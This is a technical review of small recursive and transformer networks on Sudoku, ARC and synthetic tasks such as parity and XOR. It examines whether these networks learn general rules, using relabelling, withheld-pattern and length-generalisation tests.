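This network learns from examples which cells constrain each other, whereas Komissarov's networks and the small message-passing networks of Salvatori and colleagues have the rows, columns and boxes built in. It does have the bookkeeping of a constraint solver built in: sets of candidates that can only shrink, guesses, and a fresh start after a contradiction. This bookkeeping suits any puzzle in which each cell takes one of a fixed set of values, but it works less well when the network has to infer the rule first. On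 ARC, the network solved only about 36% of tasks, and search didn't help.

Komissarov argues that networks of this kind are not really searching. On the 25-given puzzles, the networks trained with relabelling settled 94% to 96% of the blank cells in their first pass. On 6×6 puzzles, replacing random restarts with systematic backtracking didn't change which ones they solved. I don't think this contradicts the results on Sudoku-Extreme, where networks solve so few puzzles in the first round, because how much search adds depends on how hard the puzzles are for the network.

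### Whether partial grids can replace puzzles

Search makes it hard to see whether training on half-solved grids improves the network itself. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* separates the effects of search and training in an experiment on another puzzle, snowflake Sudoku. The puzzle consists of hexagons, each divided into six triangular cells that take the values 1 to 6. The six values must differ within each hexagon and around every point where three hexagons meet.

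The researchers trained one network on its own half-solved grids, as described above, and an identical one simply to predict the solution. They then tested both without search, taking the highest-scoring value in every cell after a single call:

| Training puzzles | Trained on half-solved grids | Trained to predict the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 3,957 | 98.3% | 99.3% |

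With 1,000 puzzles, half-solved grids helped about as much as several hundred extra puzzles would have. With 2,000 or more, the simpler training did slightly better. With search, the first network solved every test puzzle at all three sizes.

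## What do small networks learn from ARC puzzles?

Every Sudoku follows the same rules, so what a network learns from one set of puzzles applies to the next. Each ARC puzzle, usually called a task, has its own rule, shown only by a few pairs of input and output grids. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes a task in which a green line has to extend until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

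A network could generalise in two ways. It could apply a rule to a new grid after training on examples of that rule, or it could work out a rule from examples it was not trained on. HRM and TRM can only do the first.

### One grid and an identifier

Unlike a person solving an ARC task, HRM and TRM never receive the example pairs and the new input together. Wang and colleagues split every task into separate pairs and trained the network to produce each output from its input. A single input grid doesn't reveal the rule, so the network also receives a task identifier. The identifier selects a vector of 512 numbers from a table, and training adjusts this vector along with the network's weights. Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe the vector as the only channel between a task's examples and its test input.

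The network has no vector for a task that was not in training, so it can't attempt one. The training set therefore has to include the example pairs of the tasks on which the network will be tested. For ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, it combines the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks with 400 training tasks and 160 tasks from a similar collection, ConceptARC. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count 3,988 pairs in all. These don't include the answers to the 419 test inputs of the evaluation tasks, so the network can't have memorised those answers.

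Each task also comes with up to 1,000 transformed copies, made by rotating, mirroring, shifting or recolouring the grids, and each version has its own identifier. The table therefore holds about 876,000 vectors, or 449 million numbers, which the usual parameter counts leave out. By comparison, HRM's network has 27 million parameters and TRM's has 6.8 million.

At test time, the network answers up to 1,000 transformed versions of each test input. A program then reverses the transformations on the answers and submits the two most common grids. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) explains that ARC allows two attempts because some tasks are ambiguous.

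The obvious alternative is to give the network the example pairs as part of its input. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports why HRM's creators didn't do this. They said the change would be complex to engineer. They had also found in earlier versions that example pairs worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but identifiers did significantly better on ARC itself, which has few tasks. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison, but the result is plausible because a network that reads the examples has to learn how to infer rules in general, and 960 tasks give it only 960 different rules to practise on.

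### Which parts of HRM matter

HRM's published score on the public evaluation tasks is 41%, according to ARC Prize, which measured 32% on 100 hidden tasks that are not available online. The test run took about nine hours and included training HRM on the hidden tasks' example pairs. The lower score is only weak evidence of overfitting to the public tasks, because the two sets were not matched for difficulty and a score of 32% on 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. ARC Prize suggests that an overfitted model might have scored 10% or less. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark from 2025.

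ARC Prize then changed parts of the system and measured the effect on the public tasks:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Training on the evaluation tasks' example pairs only | 31% instead of 41% |
| An ordinary transformer with as many parameters as HRM | within about 5 points of HRM |
| Up to two segments in training and testing instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight segments instead of one | about twice the score |
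| 300 transformed copies per task instead of 1,000 | nearly the same score |
| 30 transformed copies per task instead of 1,000 | within 4% of the best score |

ARC Prize's transformer did better than the one Wang and colleagues trained, which scored less than half as much as HRM. ARC Prize replaced only the network inside HRM's training procedure, so its transformer still improved its answer over several segments. This probably explains most of the difference, given how much the extra segments helped HRM.

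Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found in *Universal Reasoning Model* that repeating layers matters more than HRM's particular design. With the same computation, a transformer with 32 separate layers solved 23.75% of tasks at the first attempt, while four layers applied eight times solved 40.0%.

On ARC, the repetition seems to help mainly during training. ARC Prize trained one network with up to 16 segments and another with a single segment, then tested both with one segment. The network trained with more segments scored over 15 points higher. Using more segments at test time added much less. Wang and colleagues likewise found that extra computation at test time barely helped on ARC, and suggest that ARC puzzles usually take only a few transformations to solve.

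### What happens with the wrong identifier

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a published TRM on the 400 public evaluation tasks. They counted only the top answer:

| Identifier | Versions of each test input | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000, with a vote | 40.00% |
| Correct | original only | 29.25% |
| Blank | 1,000, with a vote | 0.00% |
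| Random | 1,000, with a vote | 0.00% |

They suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a task-specific program, which the rest of the network then carries out. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested one trained network and did not examine its internal computation.

We can't tell from the zeros whether the network has learned a general procedure for each task or a narrow trick, because it would fail either way. Without the right identifier, it has no information about which of hundreds of rules to apply. A person who saw only the test input would fail too. The experiment does show that information about the task reaches the network through the task identifier.

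The gain of almost 11 points from voting is more informative. Rotating or recolouring a task doesn't change its rule, so a network that had fully learned the rule would give equivalent answers to every version, and voting would add nothing. But each version has its own vector, so the network can learn some versions better than others. When Gao and colleagues retrained TRM, the correct grid won the vote in 40.0% of tasks but was among the candidate answers in 64.4%. So in about a quarter of tasks, the network found the right answer for some versions but not for enough of them to win the vote.

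### Stored solutions or small programs

ARC Prize says that HRM memorises solutions to the specific tasks it is tested on. It also describes this as gradient descent using a task's example pairs to write a program for that task into the weights.

If "solutions" means answers, the first description is wrong, because the test answers were never in the training data. To solve a task, the network has to compute the right output for at least one new grid. This is generalisation from very few examples, since a task typically has only two or three example pairs plus their transformed copies.

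But the description is right that the learned solutions are specific to their tasks. Gradient descent can find the rule for a new task during training, but the finished network can't find it without more training. HRM's 32% on hidden tasks supports this view, because HRM reached that score by training on new tasks.

HRM also uses some of what it learns from one task to solve others. Removing the other 560 tasks from training lowered its score on the evaluation tasks by about a quarter. Even the network that scored 31% could transfer what it learned between 400 tasks. Training a separate HRM on each task would prevent this transfer. ARC Prize did not have time to do so but guessed that the score would be close to the 21% it gives for CompressARC, Liao and Gu's network.

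It is also unclear how general the learned programs are. Nearly all evaluation tasks have a single test input, so a program that solves that grid counts as a success even if it would fail on many other grids with the same rule.

### CompressARC and training on a single task

CompressARC tests whether gradient descent can find a rule with no other tasks to learn from. For each task, Liao and Gu train a new, randomly initialised network with 76,000 parameters for about 20 minutes on the task's example pairs and test input, without the answer. With two attempts per task, CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the easier training tasks. A U-Net, a common type of image network, solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks when also trained on one task at a time. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored about 4%, according to ARC Prize.

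The network generates the whole task, including the missing output grid, from a collection of random numbers called *z*. Training adjusts the network's weights together with the mean μ and the variances Σ of these numbers. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right) + \text{cross-entropy}$$

The cross-entropy measures how poorly the generated grids match the known ones. The KL term measures how much information *z* contains about this task, and it is zero if *z* is pure noise. Specifying every cell separately in *z* would take much more information than specifying something that all the pairs share. The loss therefore favours a short description of the task, much as weight decay favours solutions with small weights. The cross-entropy doesn't include the missing output, so the network fills it in using the description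 it has found.

In one task, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the boxes along the sides get colours that depend on their direction from the centre. For this task, 14 of the 18 arrays of numbers in *z* contained no information by the end of training. The remaining four encoded the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matched colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some repeat runs, one of the four arrays also lost its information, and the network then usually failed to find the right answer.

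However, the loss penalises information in *z* but not in the weights. If the network can store 3.6 bits per parameter, as GPT-2-style transformers can, it could hold about 270,000 bits. Eight 10×10 grids with ten possible colours take less than 2,700 bits, so the weights probably have ample room to memorise a task. In another task, Liao and Gu saw the information in one array drop sharply while the answer stayed the same, and they believe the network had memorised it in its weights. They acknowledge that penalising the weights too might improve the results.

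Much of CompressARC's success therefore probably comes from its design. Unless information in *z* distinguishes them, the network treats all colours except black alike, as well as all rotations, reflections and orderings of the examples. Liao and Gu also built in operations that suit ARC, such as shifting a grid by one cell, which they chose with help from the training tasks. CompressARC can fill in missing areas, crop a grid and connect dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate shapes or repeat an operation many times. Liao and Gu believe that each of its abilities comes from particular layers they designed for it.

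CompressARC supports the idea that gradient descent can find a small program from one task's examples, since it trained on nothing else. HRM and TRM may work differently, because they have far less knowledge of ARC built into their design and may instead learn some of it from transformed copies of a task and from other tasks. The ordinary transformer that Wang and colleagues trained on all 960 tasks only matched CompressARC's score.

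### Scores of newer networks

Several recursive networks have since improved on HRM and TRM. All four in the table use task identifiers and train on the evaluation tasks' example pairs, but the scores are not directly comparable:

| Network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Attempts | Layers | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | 2 | 2 | 100,000 |
| STRM | 50.0% | 8.3% | 2 | 2 | 100,000 |
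| Universal Reasoning Model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 1 | 4 | about 200,000 |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network | 59.5% | 11.7% | 2 | 4 | 300,000 |

The comparison between TRM and STRM is the most closely matched, because Glass and colleagues trained STRM on the same data and for the same number of epochs as the published TRM run. STRM's lead on ARC-AGI-1 is about 22 of 400 tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, the difference is less than one task out of 120.

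The Universal Reasoning Model, by Gao and colleagues, reached its scores with one attempt per task, so its advantage over STRM would be larger if both had two attempts. But it had twice as many layers as STRM and was trained for about twice as many epochs. Part of its improvement comes from an added step that mixes information between neighbouring cells. Without this step, it scored 45.3% on ARC-AGI-1. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained a two-layer version, it scored 49.75% on ARC-AGI-1 and only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-2 at the first attempt. The published ARC-AGI-2 score of 16.0% therefore seems to depend heavily on the exact set-up.

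These networks also need very long training. Neri and colleagues trained TRM for 50,000 updates with small batches of 32 examples. TRM got about 60% of the output tokens right in an average test grid, but solved none of the 419 test inputs in two attempts. Roye-Azar and colleagues stopped training after 2,500 updates, about 0.3% of the full schedule. Training accuracy was already around 90%, but at most 0.4% of evaluation tasks were solved at the first attempt. This resembles the early memorisation in grokking, but a network may get many cells right just by copying, because many ARC outputs repeat much of their input.

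In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored higher on ARC than several much larger language models. That comparison is now out of date, and even then it did not hold for the strongest language models. Liao and Gu note that OpenAI's o3 had already scored 87.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024, for over $200 per task.

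## Does solving new puzzles show that the rule was learned?

Solving new puzzles shows that a network has learned something beyond its training examples. But it may have learned only a partial pattern that gives the right answer on most puzzles of one kind and fails on others. If all the test puzzles are of that kind, the network will still score high.

People pick up such patterns too. Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, taught adults with no Sudoku experience to find the digit for one marked cell. In every puzzle, two digits appeared three times each, and one of them was the answer. Most people who didn't master the technique ended up choosing one of these two digits. They got about half the puzzles right, while guessing randomly among nine digits would get 11% right.

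The other frequent digit was a deliberate decoy. Without it, a model could have solved every puzzle by choosing the most frequent digit, and testing it on more puzzles of the same kind would not have revealed this. A useful test therefore includes cases where the rule and a likely partial pattern lead to different answers.

### Sudokus with one empty cell

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested HRM on such cases by erasing a single row or cell from completed grids. HRM often found the answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. It stayed with the right answer only about 75% of the time. Occasionally it was wrong in every segment, even with one cell to fill. HRM's design doesn't make it keep the given digits, so it can overwrite those too.

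HRM had therefore not learned a procedure that works on every valid Sudoku. Sudoku-Extreme contains no nearly complete grids, so even its large test set could not have revealed this, and HRM had never trained on such grids. On the hard puzzles it had trained for, HRM kept the right answer after finding it.

Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training. Every segment has to learn to solve a very hard puzzle, so the network gets little practice at leaving a finished grid unchanged. When they added one easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the blanks filled in, the failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9%. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a network of HRM's size that is explicitly trained to reach a stable state. It solved 91.4% of those puzzles after training on about 1,000. Its design also differs from HRM's in other ways,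 so stability may not explain the whole gain.

### Sudden answers and wrong stable states

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's loss falls smoothly from one segment to the next. But on a single puzzle, Ren and Liu found that the loss drops quickly at first and then stays level for many segments. After that, it either falls to almost zero in a single step or never falls further.

During the plateau, HRM's state often stays near a point that further segments hardly change, even though it encodes a wrong grid. In one puzzle that Ren and Liu mapped, HRM reached the solution within one or two segments if it started near the correct stable state, but stayed near the incorrect one for many segments, or permanently, if it started there.

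They suggest that the wrong states are grids with few visible conflicts. To measure this, they count repeated digits:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max(0,\; n_{d,u}-1)$$

Here *u* runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and *n<sub>d,u</sub>* is the number of times digit *d* occurs in *u*. A row with three 5s adds 2, and only a legal grid scores 0. Between the wrong state and the right one, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. A process that always reduced conflicts would get stuck in the same place, but Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM works this way.

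### Nine relabelled versions

Relabelling the digits of a Sudoku doesn't change how hard it is. But HRM's accuracy rose by 18.2 points when Ren and Liu gave it nine relabelled versions of each puzzle along with the original, converted the answers back to the original digits, and took the most common one. They also tried voting among ten checkpoints from the same training run.

| Method | New puzzles solved |
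|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| Vote among ten checkpoints | 64.2% |
| Vote among relabelled versions | 73.2% |
| Both votes | 85.4% |
| Both votes, with easier puzzles added to training | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. Most segments make no progress, and HRM reaches the solution quickly once its state happens to be near it. Extra attempts also help a lot, and Ren and Liu think they should matter less to someone who works through a problem carefully.

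Every candidate grid must already reflect much of what the rules require, because filling just ten blanks at random would succeed only about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Guessing is also compatible with having learned the rules exactly, since conventional solver programs apply them without error and still have to guess repeatedly on Sudoku-Extreme.

The relabelling result shows that HRM doesn't compute the exact rule. HRM is deterministic, so only the new labels can have changed its answers. A network that followed the rule exactly would gain nothing from relabelling, just as it would gain nothing from voting on ARC. *G-RRM* (2026) traces the differences in HRM's answers to its use of a separate vector for each digit.

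But the vote helps only because right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If HRM had learned a wrong rule that treats all digits alike, every version would give the same wrong answer and voting would add nothing. The gain is therefore consistent with both a mostly sound procedure that fails on some labellings and a large collection of digit-specific patterns, and the test can't distinguish them. Part of the gain may come from HRM's halting mechanism, because the vote excluded versions on which it never halted.

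Perfect consistency wouldn't prove that a network had learned the rule either. The digit-symmetric network in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* is consistent by design but solved only 93.7% of 9×9 puzzles.

The same researchers found that HRM and TRM solved no 4×4 Sudokus after training on 9×9 ones, and concluded that neither had learned the rules. That conclusion is too strong, because a 4×4 grid has 2×2 boxes, and a network could learn exactly which cells constrain each other in a 9×9 grid without learning which cells form a box in the smaller one. The symmetric network did solve most of the 4×4 puzzles, which suggests that it had learned something less tied to one grid size.

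### Whether the jumps are lucky

TRM's answers also appear suddenly. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* ran TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 segments instead of the usual 16. In 99.3% of the puzzles that the attention version solved late, the answer state changed most in the segment that solved the puzzle.

The unsolved puzzles were not rated harder than the others. This supports the guessing account, since a network that worked by deduction should fail mostly on the hardest puzzles. But TRM's state almost stopped changing on solved puzzles, while it kept changing on unsolved ones. TRM solved 875 puzzles at some point and never lost the solution to 859 of them. It therefore seems to respond differently to right and wrong grids, which blind guessing would not explain. TRM can get stuck in wrong stable states as well, and Glass and colleagues cite later work that uses random noise at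 test time to free both networks from them.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion about HRM. In their account, it gradually improves a solution while taking Sudoku's constraints into account. They intervened directly on the high-level state, from which HRM reads its answer:

- Preventing any update to this state after the first segment lowered cell accuracy by 9.1 points. Doing so from the middle of the run onwards had little effect.
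- Replacing an early state with a later one from the same puzzle slightly improved accuracy, and the reverse lowered it.
- Inserting the state from another puzzle moved the answer towards that puzzle's constraints and even changed some of the given digits.

These experiments show that the state carries a solution that improves over time. The results are averages over many puzzles, so they don't rule out sudden jumps on individual ones. If the jumps happen at different segments for different puzzles, the average still improves smoothly, as happens with Ren and Liu's average loss.

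The evidence that HRM uses the constraints is weaker. A linear classifier could predict from the high-level state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions the classifier used, HRM's answers changed no more than when they removed random ones. The state contains information about rule violations, but HRM may not use it in that form.

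Together, the results suggest that HRM searches among candidate grids that already satisfy many of the constraints, and that it has no reliable way to leave a bad candidate. The search can fairly be called "guessing", although the candidates reflect more of the rule than that word implies.

### Withholding one entry of a rule

Gray's experiment withholds one of the eight three-cell patterns of the odd-number-of-1s rule (also called XOR). This is a stricter test than solving new Sudokus, because predicting the withheld pattern's output from similar patterns gives the wrong answer.

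Changing one cell always reverses the answer. Of the seven visible patterns, three differ from the withheld one in one cell, three in two cells and one in all three. The patterns that differ in one or three cells have the opposite answer, and those that differ in two have the same answer. Suppose a method predicts by a weighted vote, in which a pattern that differs in *d* cells has weight *w*(*d*), and closer patterns never count for less. The votes for the right answer minus those for the wrong one are then

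$$3w(2) - 3w(1) - w(3)$$

This can't be positive, because *w*(1) is at least as large as *w*(2). Gray proves similar results for decision trees and for several methods that fit smooth functions to the data.

Two-layer transformers sometimes found the missing entry anyway. Gray counted a run as successful if the model got at least 70% of the withheld cells right. Success depended a lot on which pattern was missing. Of the 80 shorter runs, 8 succeeded, all on two of the eight patterns. The longer runs covered the other six patterns. All 40 runs on four of these succeeded, but only 7 of the 20 runs on the other two did.

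Accuracy on the withheld pattern stayed near 0% until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85%, and then rose sharply in the runs that succeeded. There are only two possible answers, so a network that had learned nothing about the missing entry should score about 50%. A score near 0% means the networks at first gave the answer that similarity predicts. A random forest, a conventional method, never got past this stage. Given the same inputs and training answers, it scored 100% on visible patterns and at most 0.4% on withheld ones.

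### How the networks found the missing entry

During training, each predicted row serves as the input for the next, so errors in withheld cells show up later in cells that count towards the loss. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two predicted rows are enough to determine all the withheld cells, with about 31 equations for an average of 12.5 unknown cells. A single row gives no information about them.

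To find out what makes the difference in training, Gray changed how predictions feed into the next row. These experiments used a more complicated rule that depends on five cells, with 8 of its 32 patterns withheld:

| Input for the next row | Accuracy on withheld patterns | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
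| None (only one row predicted) | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

Always giving the most common answer would score 62.5%. The one-row version was bound to fail, because its training data don't contain the information it needs. The comparison between probabilities and rounding is more informative, since both versions have the same later rows to learn from. With probabilities, a slight change in an early prediction slightly changes the later ones, so the gradient shows which way to adjust it. Rounding usually removes the effect of such a slight change, so the training program has to approximate the gradient.

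Smooth feedback makes success far more likely, but runs can succeed without it. On another rule, 10 of 60 runs with rounding recovered patterns that a vote among the nearest neighbours gets wrong. Success also depends on how many patterns the model sees. On the five-cell rule, all ten runs succeeded with 14 patterns withheld, and none did with 16. The proof about similarity covers only XOR, so the results on other rules are weaker evidence of what similarity can't do.

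Gray found a similar ability on a different task without this special feedback. A transformer had to identify which two operations connected a series of numbers and apply them to a new number. Training left out one of the 49 ordered pairs of seven operations. Accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2% depending on which pair was left out, compared with at most 18.2% for the conventional methods. On pairs in the training data, the transformer scored 88% to 94%. It had learned to recombine operations to some extent, but much less reliably than it handled familiar pairs.

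### Sudoku training with digits or columns left out

A withheld range can also be much larger than one entry, as in *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers* (Nam, Abdool and colleagues, 2022), which used 6×6 Sudokus and a technique called the hidden single. If every other cell in a row, column or box is full or can't take a certain digit, the remaining cell must contain that digit. A three-layer transformer received a cell and a digit, wrote out a check of the other cells one by one, and then answered whether the digit had to go in the given cell.

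The researchers restricted training by using only four of the six rows, leaving out all puzzles about columns, or using only four of the six digits as the digit to place. All the networks were almost perfect on new puzzles within their training range. Outside it, networks trained only on this technique barely exceeded the 50% expected by chance, a failure that an ordinary test on new puzzles would not have revealed.

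Adding two simpler tasks to the training largely fixed the problem for rows and columns. The networks had to check whether the other cells in a row, column or box were full, and whether a cell could take a given digit. Both tasks covered all rows, columns and digits, so the networks only had to combine familiar steps in new places.

The network still failed on withheld digits because it had tied what it learned to the digit's position in the prompt, and that position was different in one of the simpler tasks. Padding the prompt so that the positions matched, and giving that task as many written checks as the others, raised accuracy on withheld digits from about 50% to 94.4%. Changing how the network represents position also worked, and the better of two methods reached 95.5%. A network can therefore learn each step of a technique and still fail to apply it because of a detail unrelated to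 the rule.

In 2023, Abdool, Nam and McClelland tested a harder version in *Continual Learning and Out of Distribution Generalization in a Systematic Reasoning Task*. The networks were trained on the simpler tasks first, then only on a restricted set of hidden singles. With two digits withheld, the original design solved 100% of new puzzles within its training range. Outside that range, its median accuracy peaked at 58.7% and ended at 37.8%. An improved design peaked at 96.5% outside the range but fell to 72.6% with further training, while its accuracy within the range stayed at 100%.

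The most successful version used larger vectors, represented each digit with the same vector in the grid and in the text, and read the grid with a separate component. It also penalised changes to weights that had mattered for the simpler tasks. With four of the six digits and all puzzles about rows withheld, all ten runs scored above 90% on the withheld kinds of puzzle. Abdool and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes are specific to this problem and may not help elsewhere.

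### Adults who learned the same technique

The adults in Nam and McClelland's study were also learning the hidden single, on 9×9 grids. The tutorial explained one puzzle step by step, without stating a general rule. The 25 practice puzzles used the same marked cell, the same row or column, and only four digits as answers and decoys. Participants received an explanation after each mistake. The 64 test puzzles changed the digits, the position of the cell, and whether the technique applied to a row or a column.

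Only 88 of the 271 participants mastered the technique during practice, but those 88 learned it quickly. Nam and McClelland estimate that more than half of them were using it by the third practice puzzle and 94% by the tenth. Abdool and colleagues' best networks needed about 20,000 examples to exceed 90% on withheld kinds of puzzles.

New digits had almost no effect on these participants' accuracy or speed. Switching between rows and columns initially increased their time per puzzle by about 25%, from 19.6 to 24.5 seconds, and may have briefly made them slightly less accurate. Changing the cell position also slowed them a little.

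Even people who had mastered the technique sometimes chose the decoy. Nam and McClelland estimate, using a statistical model, that this happened in about 4.5% of their answers, and they treat these errors as lapses. Occasional errors are therefore compatible with having learned a rule. But people's errors didn't depend noticeably on which digits appeared, whereas relabelling the digits changes many of HRM's answers.

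The comparison is uneven because the adults had years of schooling and received explanations, and the figures on new digits and positions exclude the two thirds who didn't meet the standard for mastery. Adults who had taken algebra and geometry at school were also more likely to succeed. The results show that some people can learn a rule from a narrow set of examples and apply it widely, but they don't show that people in general do so.

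### What each test can establish

| Test | What success rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| New puzzles of the same kind | Memorising individual puzzles | A pattern that works only on that kind |
| Relabelled versions of a puzzle | Dependence on particular digits | A wrong rule that treats all digits alike |
| Withheld entries or ranges | Predicting by similarity, if similarity gives the wrong answer | Failure on other kinds of withheld examples |
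| Inspecting the mechanism | A different procedure that happens to give the same answers | Errors in parts that the inspection left out |

Accuracy alone can be conclusive if the test covers every possible input, which is feasible for modular addition but not for Sudoku. The fifteen Lattice Deduction Transformers that together solved all 422,786 test puzzles probably fail on fewer than one in 140,000 puzzles from the same source (at 95% confidence, if the test puzzles are a random sample). That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of puzzle, such as nearly complete grids.

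Failing a test can be just as hard to interpret. In Gray's experiments, most early failures came from too little training. In the 6×6 Sudoku experiments, the digit failures came from the layout of the prompt. A failure shows that this network, trained in this way, doesn't apply the rule to these cases. Further experiments are needed to tell whether the network lacks the rule or something prevents the network from using it.

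Some ways of inspecting a network also give better evidence than others. For two of the successful XOR networks, Gray fitted a formula containing the three cell values and all their products, and presents the perfect fit as confirmation that they compute XOR. But such a formula has eight adjustable numbers and can match any eight outputs exactly, so the fit adds little to the evidence from the networks' perfect accuracy. Evidence from inside the networks is more informative. A linear classifier could partly recover the neighbours' values at each position after the first layer, but could recover the XOR answer reliably only after the second. This suggests that the first layer gathers the inputs and the second combines them.

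The best evidence that a network has learned the rule still comes from modular addition, where researchers recovered the procedure from the weights and confirmed that the network depends on it. For HRM and TRM on Sudoku, researchers have found where the models store the evolving solution, but nobody seems to have worked out the steps that produce it.

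## Does the learned procedure hold for longer inputs and longer running?

A transformer can correctly answer every new example of the training length and still fail on examples only a few symbols longer. The rule for adding two numbers doesn't change with their length, so a network that fails this way on addition must have learned something that depends on the lengths in its training set. A separate test is to run a recursive network for more steps than in training, on puzzles of the same size.

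### Three obstacles in parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can read the string one symbol at a time and remember a single bit, flipping it at every 1. This works at any length but takes one step per symbol. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take in one pass a step for every symbol of a long string.

To work out whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, a transformer can instead take a shortcut, such as combining neighbouring symbols in pairs. Each pair becomes 0 if its symbols match and 1 if they differ, so 01101000 becomes 1110, then 01, then 1, which means odd. Eight symbols need three rounds, 64 need six and 128 need seven. A network with just enough layers to handle 64 symbols this way can't finish on 128.

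Another shortcut is to count. An attention step can average the symbols, and later layers can convert the average into a count and look up whether it is odd. If the training strings have at most 40 symbols, the network never learns what to answer for a count of 41. The average also becomes harder to read in longer strings. Changing one symbol must always flip the answer, but it shifts the average by 0.025 at length 40 and by only 0.002 at length 500.

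The third obstacle is that many transformers learn a separate vector for each position. If no training string reaches position 41, training never adjusts the vector for that position.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies shortcuts for simulating finite-state automata, machines that read a string symbol by symbol and have a fixed number of internal states. Parity needs two states, odd and even. The paper proves that a transformer can replace the machine's sequential steps with far fewer parallel layers, in some cases with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the string's length. It also reports that gradient-based training finds such shortcuts.

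Addition also needs only two states, carry or no carry, if the digits arrive in pairs starting from the lowest. Copying an arbitrary string is not a finite-state task, because the machine would have to store the whole string. These results explain how a shallow network can fit parity or addition at a given length, but a solution that works up to that length may not work on longer inputs.

### Short programs for transformers

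Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks extend to longer inputs. They used RASP-L, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops or branches, and a program can compare two positions or move to the next one but can't do other arithmetic with them. They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

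- A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program solves the task.
- No shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs.

Copying a string without repeated symbols meets these conditions. The program finds the current symbol in the input and outputs the one after it. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two different symbols, the lookup no longer found a unique position, and the networks failed on longer strings. Networks trained on ordinary addition or parity did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than in training.

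Training on varied lengths also matters. On a counting task, networks trained on sequences of many lengths up to 60 were nearly perfect on lengths up to 150, but networks trained on a single length didn't generalise to longer sequences at all.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the format of the difficult tasks to allow shorter programs. For addition, they labelled matching digits with the same letter and wrote the answer starting with the units digit. The sum 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4+a3b7, with the answer b1a9. With the letters, the network can match digits without calculating their positions, and with the answer reversed, it can work out each carry from the digits it has just used. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on such carries until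 the training set included more long carries.

For parity, the network wrote down the running result after each 1, so it needed only one step of the procedure per output token. Most runs trained on sequences of more than 35 symbols generalised to sequences of 50. But written steps made it harder to find the most frequent symbol in a sequence, a task that already has a short program.

### From a conjecture to a guarantee

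RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with two exact formalisms. One is C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For instance, to check whether a string contains "ab", a program counts the b's that directly follow an a and tests whether there is at least one. The other is the Limit Transformer, an idealised transformer that works at every input length. Both can use position only through repeating patterns and distances up to a fixed limit.

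The guarantee concerns an idealised learner. For each length *n*, let *U<sub>n</sub>* be the set of transformers that are correct on every input up to length *n*/2. The learner chooses one of them, *T<sub>n</sub>*, whose complexity *R* is close to the lowest possible:

$$R(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_{T \in U_n} R(T)$$

*R* combines the number of layers, the size of the weights, the numerical precision and a penalty on attention between distant positions. If a Limit Transformer with the restricted use of position can perform the task, then once *n* is large enough, *T<sub>n</sub>* is correct on all inputs up to length *n*, even though it was fitted only to inputs up to half that length. In the proof, bounded complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one is eliminated because it makes a mistake at some finite length.

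The two theories agree on the main examples:

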